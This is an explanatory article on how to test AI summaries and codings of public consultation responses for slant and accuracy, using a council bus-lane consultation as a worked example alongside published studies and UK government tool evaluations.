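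The study also reports that the models underrepresented the political centre. When given equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, they produced summaries with only 4% to 22% centrist content. However, the researchers took the articles' leanings from ratings of their publishers and the summaries' leanings from a classifier. If the classifier rarely labels a sentence as centrist, even a perfect summary would appear to underrepresent the centre. Running the classifier on the articles as well would show how much of the shortfall comes from the classifier. For the same reason, whoever codes the bus-lane comments should also code the sentences in the report.

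*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* used larger sources and checked how faithfully the summaries represented each speaker. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Each model used four methods and worked from both the original languages and an English translation, which produced 2,000 summaries. Another model then read each summary and reconstructed what every speaker had said. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech to distinguish omissions, which lowered recall, from unsupported claims attributed to the speaker, which lowered precision.

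They show why this is needed with an invented debate, in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. When a standard similarity measure was used to compare the whole debate with its summary, a summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored .72 and an accurate paraphrase scored .62. When the researchers compared the texts speaker by speaker, the swapped version scored .50 and the paraphrase .56. Three human experts also checked reconstructions for 30 speakers from the real debates and judged 96% of the reconstructions correct.

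A speaker's score depended heavily on when they spoke in the debate. When Claude Sonnet 4 summarised a debate in one step, the fitted scores were about .46 for the first speaker, .17 for someone halfway through and .22 for the last. GPT-5's scores were more even, at .50, .42 and .40. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give everyone equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern.

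It helped to summarise each speech separately, combine the results by type (issues, positions, arguments and proposals) and only then write the report. For Sonnet 4, the three scores became .38, .26 and .28, so the middle speakers' score rose and the first speaker's fell. In the news study, by contrast, changing which article came first made no significant difference in any of 195 tests, but those models read about four articles at a time, while the average debate had 25 speeches. A consultation with thousands of comments is more like the debates, so an evaluator should check whether comments from the middle of the file are missing from the summary.

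After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found that left-of-centre parties fared better in summaries by the Claude models. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern when it summarised speeches separately, but its one-step summaries left out too many speakers to compare parties. The advantage came mainly from higher recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what left-of-centre members said. The models did not noticeably attribute more false statements to their opponents.

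The cause is less clear. Speakers of languages with less text online also scored lower, even when the models worked from the official English translation. The comparison between parties did not adjust for language. Parties also differ in what they talk about and how they say it. For example, a model that kept more of the concrete proposals would favour whichever party made more of them, regardless of that party's politics.

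## Tests for errors that favour one side

An evaluator can look for slant without first deciding how much space each side deserves. If a model misreads disabled residents' comments more often than other people's, or describes the same needs differently when the patient is a woman, that is evidence of slant.

### Whose words the model gets wrong

Suppose people and a model have both coded the same sample of bus-lane comments, and the council knows a little about who wrote them. For each comment, the evaluator subtracts the human label from the model's label. The error is 1 if the model added a code, −1 if it missed one and 0 if the labels match. A regression then estimates how the error varies with the writer's characteristics:

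error = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × disability + … + random noise

If the errors fall evenly, every coefficient except b₀ should be close to zero. An F-test checks these coefficients together by comparing how well the characteristics predict the errors with how well they would by chance.

In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) define bias in this sense, as errors that are "not random with respect to the characteristics of the interview subjects". They had 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of them by hand. Three language models then coded machine translations of the interviews, using a definition and four worked examples for each code. The team compared the language models with iQual, a method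 it had helped develop, which trains a small statistical model for each code on the interviews the sociologists had coded.

The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column counts the codes for which the F-test was significant at the 5% level. With 19 codes, about one would be significant by chance alone.

| Coder | Average F1 score | Codes with uneven errors, out of 19 |
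|---|---|---|
| iQual | .54 | 1 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | .41 | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B | .29 | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | .27 | 8 |

The characteristics never explained more than about 15% of the variation in a language model's errors, but the errors were still large enough to change the findings. According to the sociologists' codes, refugees were more likely than their hosts to have low educational ambitions for their child. According to ChatGPT's codes, they were less likely, although that difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT also added some codes much more freely than others. It found secular hopes about three times as often as religious ones, compared with about 1.2 times as often for the sociologists.

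The comparison somewhat favours iQual, because it was trained on codes from the same sociologists whose codes served as the answer key. If they had consistently misread the refugees, iQual could have reproduced their errors and scored well for it. Some of the failed tests are also weak evidence of bias against a group. The regressions included the interview round as a variable, and for one of ChatGPT's ten codes, on parents who make extraordinary efforts for their child, the round was the only variable clearly related to the errors.

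A model can fail this test even if it treats everyone alike. If it misses three in ten comments about disabled parking, whoever writes them, it will make more errors on disabled residents because they raise the subject more often. Their objection is still undercounted, but the likely cause is a poor codebook entry. To check whether the model treats the groups differently, an evaluator can take only the comments that human coders marked as mentioning disabled parking and compare the model's miss rate for each group.

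Testing for errors that reverse someone's position requires no personal details. If a model records 3 of the lane's 60 supporters as opponents (5%) and 6 of the 40 opponents as supporters (15%), its mistakes favour the lane. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) counted such reversals when models rewrote people's opinions, and found that they went disproportionately in the direction the model already leaned on the topic.

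GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date. Ashwin and colleagues list Llama 3 among the keywords of the journal version, which appeared online in 2025 and in print in 2026. In that version they say that training a small model "may be preferable" to using a language model, whereas in the preprint they wrote "probably preferable".

Later results are mixed. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that three models' agreement with human coders depended mainly on how much the coders disagreed with each other, and much less on their demographic group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests for differences in error between groups of coders, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. But both studies compared groups of coders rather than groups of writers, so they show whether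 a model labels texts more like one group than another, but not whether it misreads what one group writes.

Recent models still show large differences between groups when they predict how individual people would answer a survey. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can* (2026), which tested three such models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error on one question was 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats, and GPT-5.4-mini's was 1.4 times. These ratios are a poor guide to coding errors, because a model that has to guess an answer may rely on stereotypes more than one that can read the person's own words. Newer models code more accurately than GPT-3.5 did, but an evaluator still has to check whether the remaining errors affect some groups more than others.

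### Changing one thing and summarising again

The regression needs human codes. A swap test needs only two versions of the same text that differ in one respect. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, a study from the London School of Economics, used a standard called counterfactual fairness:

P(summary | record, woman) = P(summary | record, man)

Changing only the person's gender should leave every possible summary as likely as before. The formula uses probabilities because a model may word its summary differently each time.

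Rickman started with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs in one London local authority. Llama 3 corrected the spelling and punctuation, then rewrote each description with the gender reversed, turning "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith". Rickman discarded pairs whose versions differed in the number or length of their sentences, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman", which left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

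Summaries by Gemma, a Google model, showed significant gender differences, while Llama 3's showed none on any measure. The table shows how often some words appeared.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" was so common for women because Gemma often began their summaries with phrases like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where the man's summary began with his needs. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out about women. The gap across all the summaries was modest, with Gemma using terms for physical health about 5% more often for men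 than for women, and terms for mental health about 8% more often for men.

Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone. Councils allocate care according to need, so a more positive summary might lead to a woman getting less support, even though the tone could seem to favour her. Rickman did not test whether the summaries would change care managers' decisions. Both Gemma and Llama 3 were small models released in 2024.

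Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, left the source alone and changed the instructions. Three small open models read 154 interviews in which Americans described their lives as chapters of a book. Each model wrote summaries and listed the person's core values, with five runs per interview. The team then added a sentence saying that the speaker was a Black man, Black woman, white man or white woman, and compared the values that the models listed:

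shift = (people given the value with the label − people given it without) ÷ people in the group

The interview is the same in both conditions, so real differences between people's lives can't explain a shift. With the label, one Llama model listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. All three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men.

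Many of the shifts were small. The team reported 240 comparisons (20 values for each of four groups in three models), and a dozen or more would look significant by chance at the 5% level. The result for Black men is more convincing because all three models produced something similar. Even so, stating someone's race may lead a model to treat race as relevant, and few consultation pipelines would state it.

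A resident's name or way of writing can also suggest race. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on yes-or-no questions about short texts. Changing the name usually made little difference. For example, the models were 1.2 percentage points more likely to call a person aggressive when the name was associated with Black Americans rather than white Americans.

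Changing the dialect had much larger effects. When Törnberg put the same messages into African American Vernacular English, the models were 15 points more likely to call them angry and nine points more likely to call them toxic than in Standard American English. They were also 77 points less likely to describe short self-introductions in the dialect as professional. That may partly reflect conventions about formal writing, but the difference in anger is harder to justify because the content was identical. A model using a codebook with a category for angry comments could therefore record more anger from residents who write in this dialect than from others who make the same complaint.

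Swapping names instead of the dialect can even reverse an audit's conclusion. The models were three points more likely to call someone hireable if the person had a name associated with Black Americans, but 31 points less likely if the text was in the dialect.

### A swap test on the bus-lane comments

A summary might give opponents of the bus lane too little space because of their view or because they are outnumbered. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that every model tested on two questions represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. A test can separate the two explanations by comparing summaries of comments where opponents are the minority with summaries of comments where they are the majority.

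The council has comments from 60 supporters and 40 opponents. For version A, an evaluator randomly picks 40 supporters and 20 opponents. Version B has 20 supporters and all 40 opponents. In both versions, the opponents keep their original mix of four complaints about cost to every one about disabled parking. The model summarises each version 20 times, and a coder who doesn't know which version is which measures the space given to each side. Suppose the averages are:

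| Version | Supporters' comments | Opponents' comments | Supporters' space | Opponents' space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 75% | 25% |
| B | 20 | 40 | 37% | 63% |

If the model treated the sides alike, each would get the same space when it was in the majority. Instead, the supporters get 75% and the opponents 63%:

slant = ½ × (.75 − .63) = .06

The supporters therefore get about six percentage points of the space because of which side they are on. The calculation works whether a two-thirds majority ought to get two-thirds of the space, half of it or some other share.

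Some of the difference could be chance, because a model may write a different summary each time. The evaluator should first summarise one version repeatedly and measure how much the shares vary. If their standard deviation (SD) is eight points in both versions, the 95% margin of error with n summaries of each version is:

margin = 1.96 × SD ÷ √(2n)

With one summary of each version, the margin of error is 11 points, so a six-point slant could easily be noise. With 20 of each, it is about 2.5 points. These margins apply to only one set of comments, so a claim about the model in general needs tests on many topics. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) distinguishes the fairness of a single summary from fairness across a collection. A model that favours supporters in one report and opponents in the next has no overall slant,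 but each council still gets an unfair report.

This swap leaves every comment as its author wrote it. Reversing each resident's position would be riskier. Some residents would then oppose the lane because it makes buses faster, and the model might handle their comments badly just because the reasoning is strange. Swapping personal details can also change the argument. If "I use a wheelchair" becomes "I use a bicycle" in an objection to losing disabled bays, the objection no longer makes sense. For this reason, Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, so the study can't show how the models treat women in those cases.

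Shuffling avoids this problem too. The evaluator can put the eight comments about disabled parking at the start, in the middle and at the end of the file, and count how many of 20 summaries mention them each time. The middle position is worth including because *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* reports a loss of middle speakers.

A model can treat both sides equally and still be unfair. If it always left out the smaller side, it would give supporters all the space in version A and opponents all of it in version B. Its slant would be zero, so the evaluator also has to check coverage. A good summary might also give opponents more space than it would give an equally large group of supporters, because the opponents have two reasons and the supporters have one.

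This problem is harder for tests that pair different topics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has an automated judge compare a model's answers on a left-wing topic and a related right-wing one, score the asymmetry from 0 to 2 and identify the favoured side. The score means little unless the two topics deserve the same treatment.

### Planting a known slant

All these tests rely on a person or program to notice differences. Rickman checked three automatic measures of sentiment before using any, and dropped one because it gave different scores to care records that differed only in gender.

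That check looked for false alarms. To find out what an evaluator misses, someone has to plant a slant and see who notices:

1. Write fair summaries of many sets of comments, and have people from both sides check them.
2. Copy each summary and add one kind of slant, such as leaving out disabled parking. Make half the slanted copies favour each side, and keep their lengths similar.
3. Reword some of the fair summaries harmlessly, so that an evaluator can't succeed by flagging every edit.
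4. Give the evaluator the comments and one summary at a time, in random order. Ask whether the summary is slanted and, if so, towards which side.

Two figures summarise the result:

detection rate = slanted summaries flagged ÷ all slanted summaries

false-alarm rate = fair summaries flagged ÷ all fair summaries

Suppose an automated fact-checker sees 40 summaries of each kind:

| Planted slant | Flagged, out of 40 | Rate |
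|---|---|---|
| Omission of a view | 6 | 15% |
| Loaded wording | 22 | 55% |
| Wrong attribution | 34 | 85% |
| None | 4 | 10% (false alarms) |

The fact-checker is good at catching wrong attributions, though with only 40 examples its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. It flags summaries with omissions barely more often than it flags fair ones. A combined detection rate for all three kinds of error would be 52%, which would hide that weakness. Real slants may also be harder to spot than planted ones, because they can be made up of several small choices spread across a report.

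Published tests have used similar methods on a small scale. For example, *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* swapped positions, and *COVERAGE-TRACE* altered source facts. Neither study gives detection rates for the full range of slants in a consultation report.

Human raters need testing too. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people rated summaries of AI answers for bias so that the researchers could assess an automated judge. Of the 75 raters, 26 failed a check during the study. Including a few summaries with obvious slants would help identify raters who aren't reading carefully.

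The evaluator may also be slanted. The fact-checker flagged 62 of the 120 slanted summaries. Suppose these were 38 of the 60 that were unfair to supporters (63%) and 24 of the 60 that were unfair to opponents (40%). If the council used the fact-checker to choose between two summarising systems with equally large slants in opposite directions, the one that was unfair to opponents would probably get the better score.

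## Human panels as the standard

Evaluators usually test an AI synthesis against people's judgements. The council could ask a few people to code the 100 bus-lane comments, then treat their codes as correct and score its tool against them. The score would depend partly on who those people were and whether they saw the tool's answers before giving their own.

### Setting up a panel

The council's transport officers know what the plan involves, but some of them may have written it. Workers recruited online have no stake in the result but don't know the street. A disabled resident might see sooner than either group that a comment about a mother who can't walk far is an objection to losing parking. If a panel includes all three, its members are less likely to all miss the same thing.

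Panel members practise with the codebook on comments that won't count towards the results, discuss where they disagree, and then work alone. In blind coding, they see only the comments and the codebook. In assisted coding, they also see the tool's labels and change any they think are wrong. Assisted coding is faster, but it risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value when making a judgement.

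At least two people should code each comment, because an evaluator who doesn't know how often people disagree with each other can't tell whether people's disagreements with the tool are a bad sign. If double coding every comment costs too much, a random sample will do. With 400 double-coded comments, the share on which two people choose identical labels has a margin of error of at most about five percentage points.

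Someone then has to settle the panel's disagreements, a step called adjudication. The members can discuss them, ask another person to decide or take a majority vote, and the choice can change the tool's score a great deal. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) evaluates a tool the department built with the Alan Turing Institute to sort consultation responses into themes. For eight of the 11 questions in its blind tests, three trained online workers coded every response, and a theme counted as correct if at least two of them chose it. On one question, CAT's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was .83 against the majority vote but averaged only .53 against the individual workers.

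A vote cancels out individual mistakes, so the higher figure may be the better guide to CAT's accuracy. But if only one of three coders realises that the comment about the mother concerns disabled parking, the vote would discard that code, and a tool that made the same connection would score lower for it. Panels should keep every member's original codes, and someone should read those that were outvoted.

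### How the F1 score works

Both the Department for Transport and the developers of Consult, the UK government's main tool for this work, rely on the F1 score. It combines precision and recall, which here mean the share of the tool's labels that the panel also chose and the share of the panel's labels that the tool found:

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/precision + 1/recall)

If either precision or recall is zero, so is F1. Here is how a tool might score on four bus-lane comments:

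| Comment | Panel's labels | Tool's labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster buses, disabled parking | Faster buses | 1 | .50 | .67 |
| 2 | Cost | Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Cost | Cost, faster buses | .50 | 1 | .67 |
| 4 | Disabled parking | Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average is .58. Comments 1 and 3 get the same score, although the tool omitted an objection in one and invented support in the other.

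Averaging over comments stops long ones from dominating but, like raw agreement, it gives rare themes almost no weight. If the tool coded 92 of the council's comments perfectly and filed all eight objections about disabled parking under "cost", its average F1 would be .92, far higher than any overall score for Consult, even though it couldn't recognise disabled parking at all. An evaluator should therefore publish precision and recall for each theme next to the average.

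### Consult in Scotland

The Incubator for AI, a UK government unit, developed Consult. The tool proposes themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns the approved themes to every response. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, which received 2,207 responses about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) assessed the result for the Incubator. Four Scottish officials worked on the list of themes. Six expert reviewers divided the responses among themselves, so each response had one reviewer, who saw Consult's labels and could change them. The reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 was .76.

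Each response had only one reviewer, so the team could not measure how much these reviewers would have disagreed with each other. For comparison, it used an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two reviewers had an F1 of .81 with each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time. That makes .76 look respectable, but the earlier evaluation involved different reviewers and different responses.

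Makinson and colleagues argue that policy depends more on the order of the themes than on exact counts, and they describe Consult's rankings as "near-identical" to the reviewers'. Their own example, the second consultation question, shows that this description leaves out a lot. The published table labels the ten themes by letter, and five of them are enough to show the pattern.

| Theme | Consult's count | Added by reviewers | Removed by reviewers | Reviewers' count |
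|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 |
| F | 53 | 29 | 11 | 71 |
| G | 41 | 21 | 5 | 57 |

Consult ranked theme A first with a lead of 41, but after the reviewers' edits, B was first with a lead of 79. A minister who asked for the most common view would therefore have received a different answer. The ranking measure shows very little change, because no theme moved more than one place and the same three stayed at the top. Consult also found only 185 of the 270 labels (69%) that the reviewers settled on for C, F and G. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

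The tool also rarely identified responses that fell outside its list. Reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, compared with 47 times for Consult. In nearly a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they replaced "No Reason Given", which Consult had applied even though a reader could see a reason.

Some of the 793 were not Consult's mistakes. Reviewers said they had sometimes used "Other" for responses that were just negative, or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. They thought most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list before officials shortened it, and they advised other departments to trust the original themes more.

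According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, its policy team read every response and corrected the labels where necessary, so the government could work from the corrected counts. The reviewers hoped future users could check only a sample of the responses. If they do, an error like the one that put A ahead of B could reach the final report, unless the sample is large enough to reveal it and someone corrects the totals.

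### Consult at the Department for Work and Pensions

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a later, much larger test, on a consultation about changes to disability benefits and employment support. The consultation's 17 questions drew 87,738 answers, which 125 people reviewed. In the first phase, two reviewers independently checked Consult's labels for 1,000 answers to each question. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the second phase, one reviewer checked up to 5,000 answers per question. After the consultation closed, one reviewer checked another 200 per question, in case later answers had raised new subjects.

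| Phase | Answers | Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double review | 17,000 | Reviewer and reviewer | 65% | .710 |
| Single review | 70,738 | Consult and reviewer | 73% | .816 |
| Check after closing | 3,400 | Consult and reviewer | 73% | .849 |

The Incubator concludes that Consult agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, and that its labelling is at least as good as a human process.

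Reviewers added a theme 19,047 times and removed one 6,498 times, a difference that the average again does not show. The Incubator takes this to mean that reviewers were more inclined to include themes than Consult was, but it could equally mean that Consult missed a lot. The true number of omissions is probably higher, because checking the themes already ticked is easier than searching a list for missing ones, and reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds per answer.

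In the single review, reviewers could choose "None of the above", an option Consult didn't have, and they did so for 4.5% of answers. The Incubator considers this low enough to show that the list wasn't missing any common themes. That is still about 3,200 answers, and someone would have to read them to find out whether many made the same point. The ranking analysis also excluded any theme with less than 5% of the answers to a question, and minority objections are most likely to be in those themes.

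Since the consultation was about disability benefits, the Incubator checked whether Consult did worse on answers from disabled people. It found almost no difference:

| Do you have a health condition or disability? | Answers that reviewers changed | Average F1 | "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27.0% | .819 | 4.41% |
| No | 27.6% | .815 | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 25.8% | .808 | 5.80% |

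This is good evidence that reviewers didn't correct one group's answers more than another's. It can't reveal misreadings that the reviewers accepted, and groups with equal F1 scores could still have different kinds of error, such as lost objections in one and invented objections in another. The Department for Transport ran a similar test on CAT with blind coding and also found no significant difference by disability. However, its respondents were recruited online to answer three questions, and the department warns that they may not represent the wider public.

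### When reviewers see the answers first

A more basic problem with comparing .816 and .710 is that all the reviewers started from Consult's labels. Their edits moved their labels away from Consult's and, unless they made the same edits, away from each other's.

Suppose each of two reviewers leaves 73% of answers untouched, and which answers they change is unrelated. Both will leave an answer untouched in this share of cases:

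.73 × .73 = .53

Each reviewer matches Consult on 73% of answers. Reviewers match each other on 53%, plus any answers they happen to edit in the same way. Consult therefore appears to match people better than they match each other, but this result doesn't depend on whether its labels were any good. A tool that assigned themes at random would get the same result if hurried reviewers randomly changed its themes on about a quarter of the answers.

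The actual reviewers matched on 65% of answers, not 53%. If they left about as many answers unchanged in the double review as in the single review, their edits must have overlapped, as they would if both reviewers were correcting some of the same real mistakes. Both may also have left the same short, easy answers unchanged. Either way, the 65% does not estimate how often two people would agree if they started from a blank form.

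An earlier Consult evaluation shows how little room this design leaves for people to beat the tool. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water sector in England and Wales, received over 50,000 responses. According to the summary in the Incubator for AI's *Insights*, reviewers made no changes to 64% to 69% of the labelled responses, and at least one reviewer matched Consult exactly on 83%. If 64% and 69% are the figures for two sets of reviewers, then both sets accepted Consult's labels in this share of cases:

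64% + 69% − 83% = 50%

Both made changes to the remaining 17%. Even if all those changes had been identical, they would have matched each other on only 67% of responses, about as often as they matched Consult.

Anchoring also occurs when no AI is involved. To build one of their test sets for CAT, two researchers at the Department for Transport separately coded the same 50 responses and reached a kappa of .77. For two other questions, one researcher coded all the responses and the other reviewed a tenth of that coding, and their agreement was .99. The questions were different, but a difference in clarity is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

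CAT's own scores show a similar gap. Its average F1 was .75 (range .62 to .90) on the 11 questions that people coded blind and .93 (range .91 to .96) on seven questions where social researchers edited its labels. People who hadn't seen CAT's labels failed to choose 29% of them (precision .71), while people who had seen them removed only 4% (precision .96). Anchoring may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different questions and coders, and majority voting in the blind test discarded themes that only one worker had noticed.

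A tool can agree with people more than they agree with each other even in a fair test. If coders all make different mistakes, a tool that usually gives the most common reading will be closer to each of them than they are to one another. This seems to have happened with CAT on the eight questions that online workers coded blind. On each one, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. But it did worse on the question that the department's two researchers had coded separately, where its kappa with people was .60 and the researchers' kappa with each other was .77. That comparison used only 50 responses. An assisted review can't show whether Consult is as good as the Incubator thinks, though it could well be.

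### The campaign responses

The Department for Work and Pensions also received responses through a campaign on another organisation's website. The Incubator for AI evaluated Consult on three questions from this campaign, including one about how losing a disability benefit would affect the respondent's life. In the double review, with 1,000 responses per question, Consult's F1 was about .46 with one set of reviewers and .42 with the other, while the reviewers' F1 with each other was about .48. In the single review, with 500 responses per question, Consult's F1 was about .86.

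The Incubator calls this a marked improvement but does not explain it. Policy experts may have rewritten the themes between the phases, as they did for the main consultation. The later reviewer may also have been more willing to accept what was on the screen.

The low scores show that anchoring has limits, since those reviewers saw Consult's labels and still changed many of them. They also agreed with each other slightly more than with Consult, as people would if they were correcting the same errors. The .86 is harder to interpret, because either good labels or a lenient reviewer would produce it.

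Blind coding could show whether the .86 came from the revised themes or the reviewer's leniency. New coders would apply the final list of themes to a sample from the single review without seeing any labels. If Consult's labels agreed with theirs about as well as the coders' labels agreed with each other, the revised themes had probably solved the problem. If agreement with Consult fell well short of that, the .86 came largely from leniency.

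The same idea would work for any consultation. An evaluator could randomly assign half of a sample to blind coding and half to assisted coding, with two people coding every response using the same themes. The blind half would give a fair comparison between the tool and the people. The difference between the halves would measure anchoring, so the council could judge how much to trust its cheaper assisted checks.

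The Incubator's later work on Consult doesn't fill this gap. By mid-2026, its publications list had one newer evaluation, from September 2025, on a call for evidence about digital inclusion that drew 800 responses. Policy teams thought the labelling was trustworthy but still had to read every response to write the full report.

### A blind trial in Australia

Panels can also rate finished summaries instead of coding comments. Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), ran an early trial of this kind in January and February 2024. Amazon Web Services used Meta's Llama 2 70B to summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, and ASIC staff summarised them too. The model was asked for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's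 *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

Five ASIC employees then scored the summaries without knowing that an AI had written some of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries received 61 points out of 75 and the AI's 35. The assessors complained that the AI missed key points, included incorrect information and made strange choices about what to highlight. ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the AI's work was bland but not misleading, while Amazon's draft report stated that some of the summaries contained misleading information.

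The trial is now only of historical interest as a test of AI. Llama 2 is several generations old, and the testers spent just one week adjusting the model and its instructions. The size of the trial is also uncertain. The news report puts the number of submissions at five, but FST's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that an ASIC official told the Senate committee there were around 50.

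Its design is still useful, because the assessors rated both kinds of summary on the same criteria, with no AI labels to bias them. The blinding was its weak point, as three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected the trial involved AI. They may have thought so only in hindsight, but wordy, repetitive prose could have revealed which summaries were the model's and led assessors to mark them down for being AI-written. A newer model might instead benefit if its prose is more polished than an official's. Evaluators can reduce both problems by giving all the summaries a similar length and layout, and by asking each assessor to guess who wrote them before revealing the answer.

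### When the panel has its own slant

People on different sides of an issue may see different slants in the same summary, even when blinding hides its source. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found a similar effect with television news in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985). They showed students identical coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the coverage was biased against their own side and expected it to turn neutral viewers against that side.

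The researchers identified two causes. Each group thought the facts favoured its own case, so the groups had different ideas of what fair coverage would look like. Each group also recalled more negative than positive references to its side. Students who knew more about the crisis perceived more bias.

The same thing could happen if the council asked residents whether its bus-lane summary was slanted. Suppose they use a scale from −3 (favours opponents) to +3 (favours supporters), and the summary is in fact fair. Supporters of the lane might give it −1 on average and opponents +1. A panel of six supporters and two opponents would produce this average:

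(6 × −1 + 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = −.5

The summary would appear to favour the opponents only because supporters outnumber them on the panel. Averaging each side's ratings separately, then weighting the two averages equally, brings the result back to zero.

Averaging the two sides' ratings equally fails if one side reacts more strongly. If supporters rated a fair summary −1 and opponents rated it +2, the average would be +0.5 instead of zero. Comparing two summaries is safer. Suppose supporters rate summary A at −1 and summary B at −2, while opponents rate A at +2 and B at +1. Both sides place B one point closer to the opponents, so B probably does favour them more than A does, even if one side reacts more strongly. The ratings still don't show whether A is fair. To judge that, the council could include some summaries that people from both sides had already agreed were fair, and see how far each group's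 ratings of those were from zero.

Averaging panel members' ratings won't resolve all of their disagreement. If supporters want proportional space and opponents want equal space, the average of their ratings reflects a standard that nobody proposed. The council should choose the standard beforehand and ask the panel how well the summary meets it. Members would also rely less on memory if they counted the summary's sentences for each view with the comments in front of them.

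A politically mixed panel may also leave out the people a policy would affect most. In Scotland, the officials who checked Consult's labels belonged to the policy team behind the proposed rules. Those rules would have most affected practitioners in the unregulated part of the trade, such as beauty salons, who sent in 367 of the responses. Balancing the officials politically would not have put any of those practitioners on the panel. There is no evidence that the officials misread the practitioners' responses, but a panel that included some practitioners would have been better able to notice any misreading.

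Even with five drivers and five bus passengers, the bus-lane panel could include nobody who needs a disabled bay. If two of the ten members were disabled and only they objected that the summary left out parking, the average rating would barely change. The council should publish the disabled members' ratings separately and check their objection against the comments.

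## Automated judges as the standard

A panel can't rate every summary an evaluator might want to test. If the council compared ten versions of its summarising tool on 50 sets of comments, people would have to rate 500 summaries, and then more after every change to the tool. Many evaluators therefore use a language model as the judge instead. Its scores are useful only if they tend to agree with careful people's judgments of the same summaries.

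### How a judge scores a summary

An automated judge receives a summary, usually some of the source opinions, and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what each score means. It returns scores or a verdict, sometimes with reasons. What it can detect depends on how much of the source it has, as the short bus-lane summary that left out disabled parking shows:

| The judge receives | What it can check | What it may miss |
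|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | Whether the wording is loaded | Disabled parking, since the summary never refers to it |
| The summary and one comment | Whether that comment's point appears | Whether other comments support the rest of the summary |
| The summary and all 100 comments | Both faithfulness and coverage, in principle | Points that the judge overlooks in a long file |

Some judges rate one summary at a time, and others compare two and pick the better one. Comparison suits a council choosing between two tools, but it can miss a failure that both summaries share, such as leaving out comments about disabled parking. Ratings could show that both failed, although one judge's 4 may reflect no higher quality than another's 3.

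A prompted judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, that follows written instructions. A trained judge is a model that developers have adjusted to reproduce people's ratings. It can be much smaller and cheaper, but it learns the raters' mistakes.

### DeliberationBank

DeliberationBank is a collection of opinions, AI summaries and human ratings for testing judges of both kinds. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes how its researchers built it:

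1. They asked ten questions and recruited 300 people in the US to answer each one, which gave 3,000 opinions. Five questions asked people to take a side, for example on tariffs, and five were open, such as how AI had changed their lives.
2. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries of different-sized samples of the answers.
3. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question. Each then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria and compared it with a second summary.

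General-purpose models given each rater's written opinion then rated the same summaries under the same guidelines. The correlation between their ratings and people's ratings never exceeded .4, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

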